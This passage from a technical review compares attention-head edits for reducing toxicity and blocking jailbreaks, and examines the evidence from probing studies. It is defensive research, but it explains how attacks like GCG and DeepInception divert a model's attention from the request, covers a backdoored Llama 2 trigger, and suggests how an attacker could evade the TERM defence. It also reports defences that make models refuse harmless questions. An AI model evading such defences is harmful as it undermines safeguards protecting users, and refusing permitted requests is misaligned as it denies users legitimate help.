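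The score also depends on modelling assumptions. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it could miss a head that promotes toxic text only in combination with others. The autoencoder has to capture everything that affects both the head and the label. Wang and colleagues concede that if it doesn't, the selected heads may differ from the true causes. The autoencoder could also capture too much, because if many heads respond to toxicity, it may treat part of that shared response as a background factor to adjust for. Since only heads were candidates, a high rank doesn't show how a head compares with a feed-forward neuron.

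The researchers tested the heads more directly by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the 36 heads ranked highest by PNS from Llama-3-8B reduced its ToxiGen score by 16.4%, from 0.250 to 0.209. Removing the 36 heads with the most accurate probes reduced the score by only 4.3% and more than doubled the model's perplexity, to 30.5, compared with 16.1 after removing the PNS heads. This is good evidence that PNS is the better way to choose heads and that the chosen heads contribute something to toxic output.

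Removing the heads provides weak evidence that they are necessary for toxicity, because more than 80% of the average score remained without them. Steering the same number of heads reduced the score by 27%, more than removing them did. The added vector may also counteract toxic signals from other heads, the feed-forward layers or the current token, which would explain the larger reduction.

Another experiment applied the same local steering method to different sets of heads. Steering 36 random heads lowered the score from 0.250 to 0.245, compared with 0.204 for the heads with the best probes and 0.173 for the PNS heads. The choice of heads therefore matters when the vectors are made from average differences. Wang and Veitch had found the same for truthfulness, but the advantage of the selected heads largely disappeared once they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Nobody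 has shown that toxicity would behave differently under that test, so random heads may have done poorly partly because their vectors were worse.

### One direction for many kinds of toxicity

Yi and colleagues found reasons to doubt that one global vector can suit threats, slurs and polite-sounding contempt alike. Many entries in the vectors for their six categories had opposite signs, more often in the higher layers, so subtracting the vector for insults could increase some of what makes a text threatening. The ITI researchers saw something similar for truthfulness. They found the direction that best separated true from false answers in one head, then trained a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to it. The second probe still did better than chance, so a single vector leaves some of the information about truthfulness untouched.

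The local version of CausalDetox was designed for this problem, but its results are less convincing than the best score suggests. Wang and colleagues tried five local settings on Llama-3-8B with 36 heads and a strength of 5. Only one beat the global vector's score of 0.183, and the others scored between 0.211 and 0.236. With 18 heads, the local version beat the global score of 0.238 in four of five settings, though usually by a small amount.

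The most local setting, with 64 neighbours, gave the worst score at both numbers of heads, although we might expect the closest examples to give the best vector if toxicity varied greatly between contexts. Small samples are noisy, so there could be a trade-off between relevance and reliability. But this is hard to square with the results for 256 neighbours and 36 heads, where toxicity was 0.173 with a quarter of the global vector mixed in, 0.211 with half, and 0.183 with the global vector alone. The even mixture did worse than the other two, which suggests that chance played some part in the best result.

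The researchers ran a control to show that the pairing of toxic and non-toxic sentences matters. When they shuffled the non-toxic partners among the retrieved neighbours, the toxicity score rose back to 0.248, almost the unsteered level. But shuffling shouldn't change the score under the formula they give for this test. The formula takes a simple average of the differences, which doesn't depend on the pairing because (a − b) + (c − d) = (c − b) + (a − d). Unequal weights or a wider pool of non-toxic sentences could explain some of the change, but the formula includes neither. Until someone clarifies what the program did, the control is weak evidence that the pairing matters.

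The best evidence for a shared direction is that vectors transfer between datasets. Wang and colleagues computed vectors from the ToxiGen pairs and used them on the other two datasets. On Llama-3-8B, these vectors reduced toxicity to 0.216 on Implicit Hate and 0.363 on ParaDetox, almost the same as vectors made from each dataset's own pairs (0.214 and 0.364). On Mistral-7B, the ToxiGen vectors did less well on ParaDetox, scoring 0.280 compared with 0.248 for ParaDetox's own vectors. Machine-written hate speech and ordinary online abuse therefore seem to share some of what a head registers as toxic, at least in Llama-3-8B. But three quarters of the original toxicity score on ParaDetox remained whichever vectors the researchers used, and a direction shared by all the datasets may just be the part of toxicity that is easiest to remove.

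## Experiments that redirect or rescale attention against harmful requests

Attention edits have a clearer target in jailbreak prompts than in toxic text, because a program can try to shift a head's attention from the wording that disguises a request to the request itself. Since 2025, researchers have built several defences on this or similar ideas. They judge these defences by how often the model still gives a harmful answer, so the results are little evidence of whether the same edits would stop a model from insulting someone.

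### Raising attention to the request

Li and colleagues designed DETAM around the hypothesis that jailbreaks work by drawing too much of a model's attention away from the request. They suggest that training a model to be helpful encourages it to take account of everything in a prompt, including the text an attack adds, while a safe refusal depends on concentrating on what the user is asking for.

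To find the heads where this matters, they recorded the attention weights while a model responded to jailbreak prompts. For each head they computed

S = (A_request − A_attack) / A_request

where A_request is the average attention weight on a token of the request and A_attack is the average on a token of the attack text. Averaging per token keeps a long attack from counting for more just because of its length. If a request token gets 0.02 and an attack token 0.01, S is 0.5. If the weights are the other way round, S is −1. A head's sensitivity is its average S over prompts that the model refused, minus its average over prompts that it answered.

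This score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a head that puts almost no attention on the request can get a large negative score (−9 for weights of 0.001 and 0.01). A few prompts with scores like this could dominate the head's average.

The paper also gives two opposite rules for choosing heads. The rule in the method description selects heads whose sensitivity is below −α, while the rule in the later analysis selects those above α, with α set to 0.1 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.03 for Vicuna-13B. The second rule fits the hypothesis better because it selects heads that favour the request more strongly when the model refuses.

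The program first finds the request in each new prompt. Li and colleagues do this by prompting a model to state the user's hidden intention in 20 tokens. Llama 2 needed three worked examples to do this. The program then raises the attention weights on the corresponding tokens in the selected heads.

The formula for this last step can't be right as printed. It multiplies entries of the attention mask by a factor β, which is 5 in the experiments. But the mask is zero for every token that a head may attend to, and five times zero is still zero. The formula also applies the factor to rows of the mask, which normally stand for the tokens doing the attending. The appendix corrects neither problem. The accompanying text describes a more sensible operation, in which the program amplifies the weights on the request by β and then normalises all the weights. This is equivalent to adding ln 5, or about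 1.6, to the request's attention scores before softmax. A share p of a head's attention becomes

5p / (1 + 4p)

so a request that had 10% of the attention gets 36%. One that had 50% gets 83%, and one that had 1% gets only 5%.

DETAM makes this change only for the first few tokens of a response, for much the same reasons as SafeDecoding.

Changing the attention weights only makes the head outputs carry more information from the request. The rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers, still has to turn that information into a refusal, so DETAM would presumably do little for a model that answers the same request when a user states it plainly.

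### DETAM compared with SafeDecoding

Li and colleagues tested both methods on 100 harmful requests, each combined with five attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, measured first by a search for refusal phrases and then by a GPT-4o judge.

| Test set | No defence | SafeDecoding | DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 72%, 59% | 4%, 0% | 5%, 1% |
| DeepInception | 90%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% |
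| DSN | 72%, 49% | 23%, 14% | 7%, 1% |
| RS | 86%, 76% | 1%, 0% | 2%, 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 89%, 75% | 31%, 24% | 6%, 6% |
| Average | 81.8%, 61.6% | 11.8%, 7.6% | 4.0%, 2.2% |

DETAM's lead comes entirely from two test sets, DSN and ReNeLLM, and SafeDecoding did slightly better on the other three. Li and colleagues trained SafeDecoding's expert for Vicuna-13B themselves because Xu and colleagues hadn't released one. They followed the published instructions, but SafeDecoding's results depend heavily on how well the expert suits the model, so a better expert might have narrowed the gap.

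On Llama-2-7b-chat, where a published expert was available, the two methods nearly tied. SafeDecoding's average attack success rate was 1.8% by refusal phrases and 1.0% by the judge, and DETAM's was 1.2% and 0.8%. With 500 prompts, those differences amount to three responses and one response. Llama 2 may be too easy to defend to tell good methods apart. *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (Arai, Shibahara and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on the same model with a different edit, which moves the outputs of selected heads towards those associated with refusal. That edit lowered the average attack success rate from 39.3% to 1.1%.

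A further test used 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection based on strategies that real users have tried. On Vicuna, DETAM let through 26.5% of the prompts and SafeDecoding 35.0% when measured by refusal phrases, but both let through 10.5% by the judge's count. PAT and Goal Priority, two defences that work on the prompt instead, did slightly better by the judge's count, at 8.5%. DETAM's advantage over SafeDecoding on Vicuna therefore holds only for some attacks.

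DETAM needs no trained expert, but asking a model for the user's intention roughly doubles the time per response, whereas SafeDecoding added 3 to 7% in tests by Xu and colleagues. Li and colleagues suggest having the model write out the intention before its answer, which would avoid the extra run. DETAM reduced Llama 2's ability to follow instructions less than SafeDecoding did. The undefended model met every requirement of a prompt in 29.4% of cases, compared with 26.6% with DETAM and 22.2% with SafeDecoding. Both defences also made the model refuse more harmless questions on XSTest, raising the refusal rate from 32% to 66% with DETAM and 78% with SafeDecoding. On ORBench-Hard, a larger and harder set of such questions, the undefended model already refused 92%, which DETAM lowered to 86% and SafeDecoding raised to 99%.

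Before DETAM edits any attention weights, a model works out what the user really wants. That step alone could be a useful defence, because the program could check the extracted request and refuse if it is harmful. None of the six rival defences tested uses this step, so the experiments don't show how much the attention edit adds beyond extraction.

### Does it matter which heads DETAM edits?

Li and colleagues selected heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and edited the heads at the same positions in Llama 3 8B, a newer model. This reduced the success rate of attacks in the RS set from 96% without a defence to 4%. They were surprised that the heads transferred so well.

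But editing random heads also reduced the rate, from 96% to 22%, about 80% of the full improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from raising attention to the request in some set of heads, and the rest from how the heads are selected. Wang and Veitch similarly found that, for truthfulness, random heads often did as well as carefully chosen ones once the edit itself was good enough. The random-head result also makes the transfer between models less surprising.

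Editing too many heads caused its own trouble. As Li and colleagues lowered the threshold α, so that more heads qualified, attack success first fell and then rose again. The text had started to break down into meaningless tokens, and a search for refusal phrases counts nonsense as a successful attack. (The rates they quote for this test, 40% falling to 25% on DSN, are higher than the 18% that they report elsewhere for the undefended model, so the set-up was probably different.)

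DETAM also helped against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. In a poisoned version of Llama 2, the trigger produced a harmful answer every time, and two rival defences did not lower that rate. DETAM reduced it to 8%. This supports the idea that attention to the wrong tokens is part of the problem, since a trigger works only if the model detects it in the prompt.

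### Sharpening attention without locating the request

A simpler approach does away with the search for the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, had measured a fall in attention to harmful requests as attacks became more successful. Their defence, Attention Sharpening, makes a head concentrate on whichever prompt tokens already get the most attention. It divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before softmax:

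new weight on token i = A × exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the usual attention score of prompt token i, and A is the prompt's total attention before the change. Because A stays fixed, sharpening moves attention within the prompt without taking any from the response so far.

The effect is the same as raising each weight to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0.2 they become 0.88 and 0.12. If the request is the token with weight 0.4, sharpening is counterproductive because it lowers that weight.

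Sharpening can still help when the request receives less total attention than the attack. Suppose one request token has a weight of 0.2 and eight attack tokens have 0.1 each. At T = 0.5, the request's share rises from 20% to 33%, because its token has more weight than any single attack token. Sharpening therefore favours the request only where the attack's attention is spread thinly across its tokens.

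Hu and colleagues concede that the attention may shift to the attack text instead. They argue that this would also defeat the attack, because the model would overlook the harmful request and write about something else. (The paper says "on-topic harmful responses", which must be a slip.) That is plausible for some prompts, but it wouldn't restore the model's ability to recognise a harmful request. A measured drop in attack success doesn't show whether the model refused or wrote about something else.

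The researchers tested sharpening on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only prompts that had already jailbroken them, so attack success started at 100%. Sharpening reduced it to 51% on average, with results ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 to 75% on Mistral. Because the models sampled their responses at random, some of those prompts might have failed on a second attempt even without sharpening. Unless the researchers also reran the undefended models, part of the improvement could be chance.

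The defence made ordinary answers slightly worse. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, the models' answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 83.2% of the time without the defence and 80.7% with it. Token Highlighter, an earlier defence by the same researchers that shrinks the embeddings of suspicious tokens, did slightly better on both measures, with a 48% attack success rate and an 82.9% win rate. Sharpening has the advantage of needing no gradient and no extra run of the model.

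Attention Sharpening also helped against attacks that could adapt to it. When Hu and colleagues ran GCG directly against the defended models, its average success rate fell from 42% without sharpening to 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of the drop came from models that were easy to attack without sharpening. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B.

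Attention Sharpening is a weak defence compared with DETAM, though the two papers used different prompts and judges. The difference makes some sense, because DETAM is given the location of the request, while Attention Sharpening relies on the existing attention scores, which a jailbreak distorts.

### Rescaling each dimension of a head

DETAM and Attention Sharpening change which tokens a head draws from. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) instead rescales the head outputs and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The goal was to repair one known weakness, represented by the Past Tense test set, without disturbing anything else.

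They began with a circuit analysis, which estimates how much each connection between parts of a network contributes to a response. They ran it separately on requests where the attack worked and requests where it failed, then kept the attention heads that appeared only when the attack worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, that left roughly ten of 1,024 heads.

Unlike the search in CausalDetox, this one included the feed-forward layers. But the same feed-forward layers appeared in the circuits for successful and failed attacks, so the comparison couldn't single any of them out. They could still play a role in the jailbreak, because the analysis treated each feed-forward layer as one unit. If successful and failed attacks activated different neurons within the same layer, that layer would still have appeared in both circuits.

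Each selected head then gets one factor for each dimension of its output (128 in Llama 3.1 8B). Park and colleagues train these factors to make refusals more likely, while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

The full version of ASGuard adds a step that does retrain the model. It fine-tunes the weights on refusals while the scaling is on, then removes the scaling. This is meant to make the model learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads. The table shows attack success on Past Tense for each version and the effect of setting the selected heads to zero.

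| Model | No defence | Heads set to zero | Scaling only | Scaling and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% |

Only the two middle columns show what an attention edit can do by itself. Setting the selected heads to zero lowered attack success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads, so the selected heads contribute to the weakness but don't account for most of it. Scaling the heads lowered attack success more than removing them in every model, which suggests that the trained factors do more than remove a bad signal. They may make the heads promote refusal. Similarly, steering vectors lowered toxicity more than removing heads did in the CausalDetox experiments.

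Scaling alone also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.2 to 64.3 for Llama and from 72.2 to 50.3 for Gemma. Fine-tuning afterwards restored both scores almost exactly, but a defence that includes fine-tuning no longer leaves the model frozen. Llama also refused harmless but suspicious-looking requests much more often, with or without the fine-tuning.

Scaling attention heads is more similar to retraining than it looks. A head's output goes straight into its output matrix, so a program can multiply the scaling factors into that matrix once and then run the model as usual, with slightly different weights. Scaling differs from retraining in how little it changes, about 1,300 numbers for ten heads.

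Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if a search can trace the weakness to a few components. They also expect problems with models that split their feed-forward layers into experts, and note that some small models are too sensitive for edits to individual attention heads.

### Learning where and how much to scale

ASGuard chooses heads and then learns how to scale them. AttentionSwitch, which Obidov and colleagues published in November 2026, learns both at once, on the grounds that the best heads to scale depend on what the scaling does. It multiplies the whole output of a selected head by one positive number:

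factor = exp(λ tanh(q·w/√d + b))

Here q is the head's query at the current token, rescaled to a standard size, d is its length, and w and b are learned. The factor therefore varies from token to token. With λ = ln 5, it always lies between 0.2 and 5, so AttentionSwitch can weaken or strengthen a head up to fivefold but can't silence it. In the worked example, a head added 1.0 to a toxic direction, and a feed-forward neuron that responded to the result added 3.6. The strongest reduction would cut the head's part to 0.2 and the neuron's to 1.2, lowering the total from 5.2 to 2.0, compared with 1.2 if the head were silenced.

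Training has three stages. The program first learns factors for all the heads. It then searches for the best subset of heads, adding random noise to their scores to try different subsets, while still adjusting the factors. Finally, it fixes the subset, 20% of the heads by default, and refines the factors for those heads only. The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals like those the model already gives, and harmless prompts with the model's ordinary answers. The controller has on the order of 10,000 parameters and took about a minute to train with 30 examples.

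AttentionSwitch scales attention heads only while the model processes the prompt, and relies on the key-value cache to carry the effect into the response. This increases the time per response only slightly, from 197 milliseconds to about 202. DETAM and SafeDecoding instead act only as the response begins.

Obidov and colleagues tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts that hadn't appeared in training, divided evenly among nine types, six of which were also new to the defence. With 120 training examples, half of them harmful, OpenChat-3.5's rejection rate for harmful prompts rose from 43% to 97%, DeepSeek-7B's from 62% to 99%, and Vicuna-13B's from 78% to 100%. Even with 30 examples, OpenChat rejected 92%. It still answered 97 to 98% of ordinary instructions, down from 99%.

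Training may not need to include any jailbreaks. In one test, all 15 harmful examples were plain requests, and the average rejection rate across the five models was 96.4%, compared with 96.6% for a mixture that included jailbreaks. This suggests that the scaling strengthens a general tendency to refuse, rather than only cancelling the effect of particular attacks.

Attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded more often. When GCG and PAIR targeted the defended models directly, the average rejection rate was 85%, up from 59% without a defence. The adaptive version of GCG still succeeded 29% of the time on DeepSeek-7B.

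The comparisons with other defences need care. Ordinary fine-tuning was an easy baseline to beat in these experiments because it often left models that refused nearly everything and scored about 24 on MMLU, which is what guessing would give. ASGuard, designed for a narrower purpose, hardly changed DeepSeek-7B's rejection rate. On OpenChat with 120 examples, it matched AttentionSwitch at 98%, but the model then answered only 71% of ordinary instructions.

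### How many heads does it take?

Attention steering is most attractive if a few heads control the behaviour. Obidov and colleagues tested whether they do by limiting the share of heads that AttentionSwitch could scale. The table gives the average rejection rate across the five models, which was 71% without a defence.

| Heads scaled | 30 examples | 60 examples | 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
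| 10% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 95.8% | 96.7% |

Scaling 1% of the heads gave an average rejection rate of 82% across the three amounts of training data, and scaling 20% gave an average of 98%. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% is about ten heads and 20% is about 205. This is evidence against the idea that a few heads are enough, at least for a defence that has to cover many kinds of attack.

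These results don't rule out the idea that a small set of heads may be enough in some models. Each factor was limited to between 0.2 and 5, which restricts what ten heads can do, and a stronger edit might have a larger effect. The 1% results also varied widely between models, with a standard error of 8 or 9 points. ASGuard got a large reduction on Llama 3.1 with about ten heads, although it targeted a single type of attack and used a separate factor for every dimension. Perhaps refusal in general depends on many heads, and a narrow weakness on only a few.

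Scaling all the attention heads gave lower rejection rates than scaling 20% of them, especially with little training data. That could be because a larger set of scaling factors is harder to learn from 30 examples.

The choice of heads seems to matter somewhat. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, 71 to 79% of the selected heads were the same from one run to the next, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the search finds something stable in the models. But selecting heads this way improved the rejection rate by only a few percentage points. With 30 examples, the rate was 92.3% when scaling every head, 94.7% when scaling the heads that ASGuard's procedure would choose, and 96.6% with the joint search. Neither alternative used random heads, which would have been a more revealing comparison after the DETAM result.

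Letting the factor vary with the token made a much bigger difference. When each head had a single fixed factor, the average rejection rate dropped from 96.6% to 82.9%, and OpenChat's rate dropped from 92% to 56%. Choosing the heads before learning the factors, instead of at the same time, lowered the rate by only about 4 points. Giving each dimension its own factor, as ASGuard does, did not improve rejection and made the models answer slightly fewer ordinary instructions.

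Fixed factors did not do nearly as well as AttentionSwitch, which suggests that the problem is not simply that certain heads promote harmful answers and need turning down. The same head apparently needs different treatment at different tokens, so AttentionSwitch learns, in part, a detector that sets the strength of the intervention based on each selected head's query.

### Reading attention but editing the whole layer

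Another defence from November 2026 uses attention only as a detector. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely the heads in one layer spread their attention, and use the result to control a change to the residual stream. Their measure is normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the pᵢ are a head's attention weights over n tokens. H is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47.

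Harmless prompts differ widely in entropy, so the absolute value isn't much use. Dang and colleagues therefore take an average over the last part of the prompt as a baseline. As the model writes, the program checks whether the entropy has risen above that baseline by more than a small margin. It puts the deviation on a standard scale and keeps a running average of the result, C, which stays between 0 and 1. Then it multiplies everything that the layer adds to the residual stream at the most recent positions by

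ω = 1 − βC, limited to the range from −1 to 1

where β sets the strength. At ω = 1 nothing changes. At zero the layer contributes nothing, and below zero its contribution reverses.

In the "You fool" example, the attention head added (0.20, 0.80) to the residual stream and the feed-forward layer added (0, 2.00), so the layer as a whole added (0.20, 2.80), and the further insult had a probability of 0.83. That probability falls to 0.57 at ω = 0.5, 0.27 at ω = 0 and 0.03 at ω = −1. Most of what TERM removes in this example came from the feed-forward layer. TERM can change that contribution directly, which methods that edit heads can't do, but we can't tell from its results which part of the layer was responsible.

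Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven collections of jailbreak prompts. TERM raised the average share of attacks that failed from 38% to 97% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 41% to 98% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 89% on Gemma 2 9B. Unusually, the models also refused fewer harmless questions. TERM needs no training, but someone has to choose a suitable layer for each model. Models using it generated text at 94% of their original speed.

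Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the reversal was essential. When ω couldn't go below zero, only 42% of attacks on Llama failed, compared with 38% with no defence. Weakening the layer or switching it off therefore did almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement came from pushing the residual stream the opposite way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer's output was the source of the harmful answer, because removing it should then have helped. The reversed update may work more like a steering vector derived from the model's own activations.

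The attention signal still mattered for deciding when to intervene. Without the prompt's own baseline, TERM stopped 94% of attacks but also refused 78% of harmless questions. Without the running average, the figures were 94% and 83%. The entropy measure therefore seems to help the defence distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the edit it controls isn't confined to attention.

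TERM's benefits varied by model. The share of failed attacks rose from 45% to 87% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B and from 80% to 85% on Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-9B had little room to improve because it already resisted 94.6% of the same attacks without TERM; with TERM, it resisted 95.6%. Old collections of jailbreak prompts are becoming a poor test for newer models. Dang and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to TERM for future work. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for prompts that keep the entropy close to its baseline, which would barely trigger the scaling.

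## What probes and attention measurements reveal about toxicity

Several steering methods choose or weight attention heads by how well the heads' outputs separate toxic text from harmless text. These measurements only observe the model, so they can show where toxicity is detectable but not whether the model uses that information.

### What a linear probe can tell us

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one component, such as a head output or the residual stream at one layer. To build one for toxicity, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the component's vector h for each text, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

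predicted probability of toxicity = σ(w · h + b)

comes close to the labels. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then test the probe on texts that they held back.

High probe accuracy shows that the component's activations contain information that separates the two groups of texts, but not that the model relies on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from a small network's activations with accuracy well above chance, even when the property varied at random and so couldn't help with the network's task.

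The earlier worked example shows why probing can't identify whether toxicity comes from attention or feed-forward layers. Replacing the insult with a second neutral word would lower the head's contribution from 1.0 to 0.2, the neuron's from 3.6 to 1.2 and the total from 5.2 to 2.0. A probe on the head, the neuron or the residual stream would separate the two texts perfectly, even though the difference reached the neuron only through the head. A probe on a component whose output no later layer uses could separate them just as well.

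Probes can also succeed by relying on superficial cues. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words. Such a probe may do little more than recognize those words, so it would be a poor guide to where polite-sounding contempt comes from.

Like CausalDetox's head scores, many toxicity probes reflect text that the model reads rather than text that it writes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's own writing. The model responds to toxic comments with up to 64 tokens, each layer's activations are averaged over those tokens, and a toxicity classifier labels the response. But once the model writes a slur, the slur becomes part of its input, so even this probe may be detecting words that the model has already written.

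### Translating feed-forward neurons into words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found a way to read feed-forward neurons without labelled texts. They applied the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores to each neuron's fixed output vector. Ignoring the rescaling in between, a neuron's direct effect is

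change in a token's score = activation × (the token's row of the matrix · the neuron's output vector)

In the "You fool" example, this is the 2.00 that the first neuron added to the insult's score. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can list a neuron's top words before running any text through the model.

Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Graduate students looked for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-ranked tokens, and counted a pattern if at least four tokens shared it. One neuron's list included coffee, tea, soda and burgers. The students matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The lists are therefore meaningful, but most tokens fitted no pattern, and people evidently find some patterns in noise. When the researchers projected a whole layer's output instead, the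 students matched only 12% of the tokens, excluding patterns of common words and punctuation.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, combined this projection with a probe to look for toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. They trained the probe on comments from a collection of about 560,000 online comments, using the final layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing what share were toxic. If 90% were harmless, always answering "not toxic" would score 90%. They then compared the probe's direction with the output vectors of the model's 98,304 feed-forward neurons and kept the 128 most similar.

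Many of these neurons had abusive words at the top of their lists. One list included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another had "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and several consisted mostly of obscenities. Even this small model seems to have had separate neurons for different kinds of abuse, which is another reason to doubt that a single steering vector can cover every kind.

The researchers also tracked the probability of one swear word through GPT-2's layers, using 295 prompts that led the model to produce it. They applied the model's output step to the residual stream after each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. The largest rises in the word's probability all came from feed-forward layers.

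These results suggest that feed-forward layers are the source of toxic words, but neither proves it. Lee and colleagues compared their probe only with feed-forward neurons, so no attention head could have appeared among the 128. CausalDetox has the opposite limitation because it considers only attention heads. The experiment with the swear word included attention, but it attributes each rise to whichever part made the last addition. In the worked example, it would attribute 3.6 to the neuron, although 3.0 of that depended on the head.

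Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. A GPT-2 neuron's activation never falls far below zero, so an active neuron raises the scores of the words at the top of its list. In the gated layers of most current models, an activation can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then lowers those scores, so a list of insults doesn't by itself show that the neuron promotes them.

### How training data changes what head probes find

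Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a probe on each attention head, as in ITI, to test how a model's training data affects its representation of toxicity. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 384 attention heads, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. 4chan text made up 0 to 25% of the training data.

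They reasoned that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to give some concepts overlapping directions. They measured a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other. In tiny transformers with 12 features and a four-dimensional residual stream, a rare feature's overlap fell as more of the training data contained it, until it was about the same as that of the other features. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering abuse out of the training data could leave the model with a toxic direction that overlaps with those of harmless concepts. Steering along it would then disturb those concepts too.

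To test this in Olmo, the researchers recorded each head's output at the last token of 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the 25% version than in the version with no 4chan text. This difference is small, but the 25% version also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which are the ones ITI steers.

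Li and colleagues then steered the 30 best heads in every version. The version with 10% 4chan text gave the best results. The table compares it with the version trained on filtered text alone. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen prompts, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
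|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. But weak steering of the version with 10% 4chan text left less toxicity than strong steering of the filtered version, and it harmed predictions much less. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered filtered version.

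All the versions had the same architecture and the same amount of filtered text, so the results suggest that how a model encodes toxicity depends on its training data. (The versions with more 4chan text also had more text in total, which might explain some of the difference.) A list of toxic heads from one model may therefore be wrong for another model with the same architecture trained on different data.

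The evidence linking the probe results to the steering results is limited. Li and colleagues compared probe accuracies only at 0% and 25% 4chan text, so we don't know whether toxicity was most separable in the version that responded best to steering. The 4chan text also helped methods that don't target selected attention heads. A written instruction to be respectful lowered the toxicity score by 9 points in the filtered version and by 20 points in the 10% version, where preference training also worked better. Toxicity may therefore have become easier to separate throughout the network. The researchers trained no probes on feed-forward layers, so they can't tell whether the change was specific to attention.

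### Attention to the harmful part of a prompt

Attention weights can be measured directly, without a probe. Hu and colleagues, whose work on jailbreaks led to Attention Sharpening, measured how much attention a model gives a harmful request just before it starts to respond. For each head, they added up the last prompt token's attention weights on the request and compared the total with what the same request received on its own:

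attention ratio = attention to the request within the attack prompt / attention to the request alone

The experiment used GCG on 100 requests and four models. GCG is an attack that adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps changing the string to make the model comply. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The string stayed 60 tokens long, so a growing prompt can't explain the fall. The ratio also fell in the other three models.

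For two other kinds of attack, the researchers replaced part of the attack text in finished jailbreak prompts with the letter "x". When they left more of the attack text in place, the attack succeeded more often and the ratio was lower.

But this doesn't show that lost attention causes a jailbreak to succeed. GCG selects strings for their effect on the response, and the attention a string attracts may not be what changes the response. Any text that attracts attention takes some from the rest of the prompt. A useful test would be to add harmless text that draws away as much attention and see whether the model still refuses.

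Hu and colleagues also found that stronger settings of two existing defences raised the ratio and lowered attack success. This finding has the same weakness, because both defences alter the prompt's tokens or their embeddings, which can affect the response in many ways besides changing attention. DETAM's results are better evidence, because DETAM directly raises attention to the request.

The ratio is also a crude measure. A head whose attention to the request falls from 0.01 to 0.003 counts as much as one whose attention falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and heads unrelated to safety count as much as relevant ones. The ratio leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show how much information about the request the heads still pass on.

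A model needs to attend to a harmful request to refuse it, but when it is about to repeat an insult, it may be attending to the insult too much. Reducing attention to toxic text, rather than increasing it, might therefore help prevent toxic output.

### Reading both parts of the same model

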